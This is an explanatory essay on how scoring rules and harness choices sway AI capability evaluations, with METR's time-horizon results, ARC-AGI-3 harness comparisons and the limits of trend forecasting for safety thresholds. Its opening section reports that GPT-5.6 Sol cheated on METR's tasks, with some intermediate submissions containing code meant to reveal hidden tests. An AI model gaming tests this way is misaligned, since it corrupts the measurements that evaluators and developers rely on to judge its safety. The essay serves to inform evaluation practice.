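Scores on agent tasks depend on rules that a multiple-choice test doesn't need, such as what counts as cheating and how much the model can remember. Changing these rules can shift a score far more than rerunning the test does.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

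| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart suggested, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

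The small number of long tasks adds to the uncertainty. The suite has over 100 tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes, but only the longest help to measure a very capable model. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of these. If a result depended on ten long tasks, a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

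The second case involves the harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

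| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores differ by 37 points, whereas repeated runs of the same coding agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study differed by at most 6. The harness also changes how reasoning effort affects the score. With the Standard harness, the score mostly rises with effort, although the model scores twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. With the Provider Adapter, effort makes almost no difference.

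OpenAI had already found a similar effect in its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly.

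Comparing scores across the two harnesses produces a false trend. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, many outlets compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness compares developers' models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a safety evaluator needs to know, since users will have those features.

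### Steady trends and narrow thresholds

The best argument for forecasting frontier capabilities is that broad measures have followed fairly steady trends. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that frontier models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, close to the earlier figure of four months.

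But even a broad trend can change speed. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Extending the old trend over that year would have predicted only about half of the actual gain. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, with considerable uncertainty, and rules out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

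The estimate also depends on which models and methods the analyst uses. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, notes that it varies more between methods than the interval suggests. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone could be seen as one jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the unreleased ones make the acceleration clear. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't fully check the analysis.

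A safety threshold usually concerns something much narrower than what a capability index measures, such as whether a model can carry out AI research without people. A model can improve on the index while still being weak at an essential part of that work. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, the models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

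Benchmarks favor tasks whose answers software can check, so the whole trend may overstate how well models do real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He concludes that models handle much shorter tasks in practice, and that at an 80% success rate, the task length in OpenAI's internal data grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Real tasks are messier and harder to measure, so this gap doesn't make the benchmark trend wrong, but it does mean that a benchmark forecast can't replace a forecast of research productivity.

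The opposite error is also possible, because an aggregate measure may be evidence that a company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by thezvi, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Her interpretation depends on a change in the rate of progress, which a forecast that assumed a steady trend would have missed.

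### Decisions a forecast can support

| Decision | What a forecast can contribute | What needs direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model's size or data mix | Loss forecasts and rankings from small models | The chosen mix, in a larger model |
| Funding a large training run | A range for loss or average scores | The finished model |
| Scheduling safety tests and safeguards | The earliest plausible date for reaching a threshold | Whether the model has reached it |
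| Releasing a model | A warning that a test result looks implausible | The post-trained model, with the tools users will have |
| Planning for effects on research or jobs | A rough direction for benchmark performance | Results from real work |

Forecasts are most useful for design choices, where an error costs money and the developer can check the result. Meta used small runs to predict that the best use of its compute was to train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens. It trained one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Loss changed little around the best size, so a moderate error would have done little harm. Meta also used small models to compare data mixes, then trained a larger model on the leading candidate and tested it before committing.

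Forecasts are more useful for deciding when to run safety tests than for deciding that a test is unnecessary. Suppose a policy requires new safeguards once a model reaches a time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month. If horizons double every four months, GPT-5.6 Sol's successors would reach that level in about 15 months if its current horizon is 11.3 hours, but in less than five months if it is 71 hours. The highest estimate of its current horizon already exceeds 160 hours. A cautious developer would schedule the next test based on the earliest plausible date.

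METR has used trends in this way and then checked them. It judged that incremental improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves without permission. It later measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which was on trend. It also considered whether changes in the model's design or training had created new risks, which a time horizon alone can't show.

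The time horizon was unusable in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, so METR relied more heavily on the long-term trend, along with other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well have been right, but a trend can't rule out a model that departs from it. A stronger test would need long tasks that the model can't cheat on, a harness that brings out its full ability, and scoring rules fixed before anyone sees the results.
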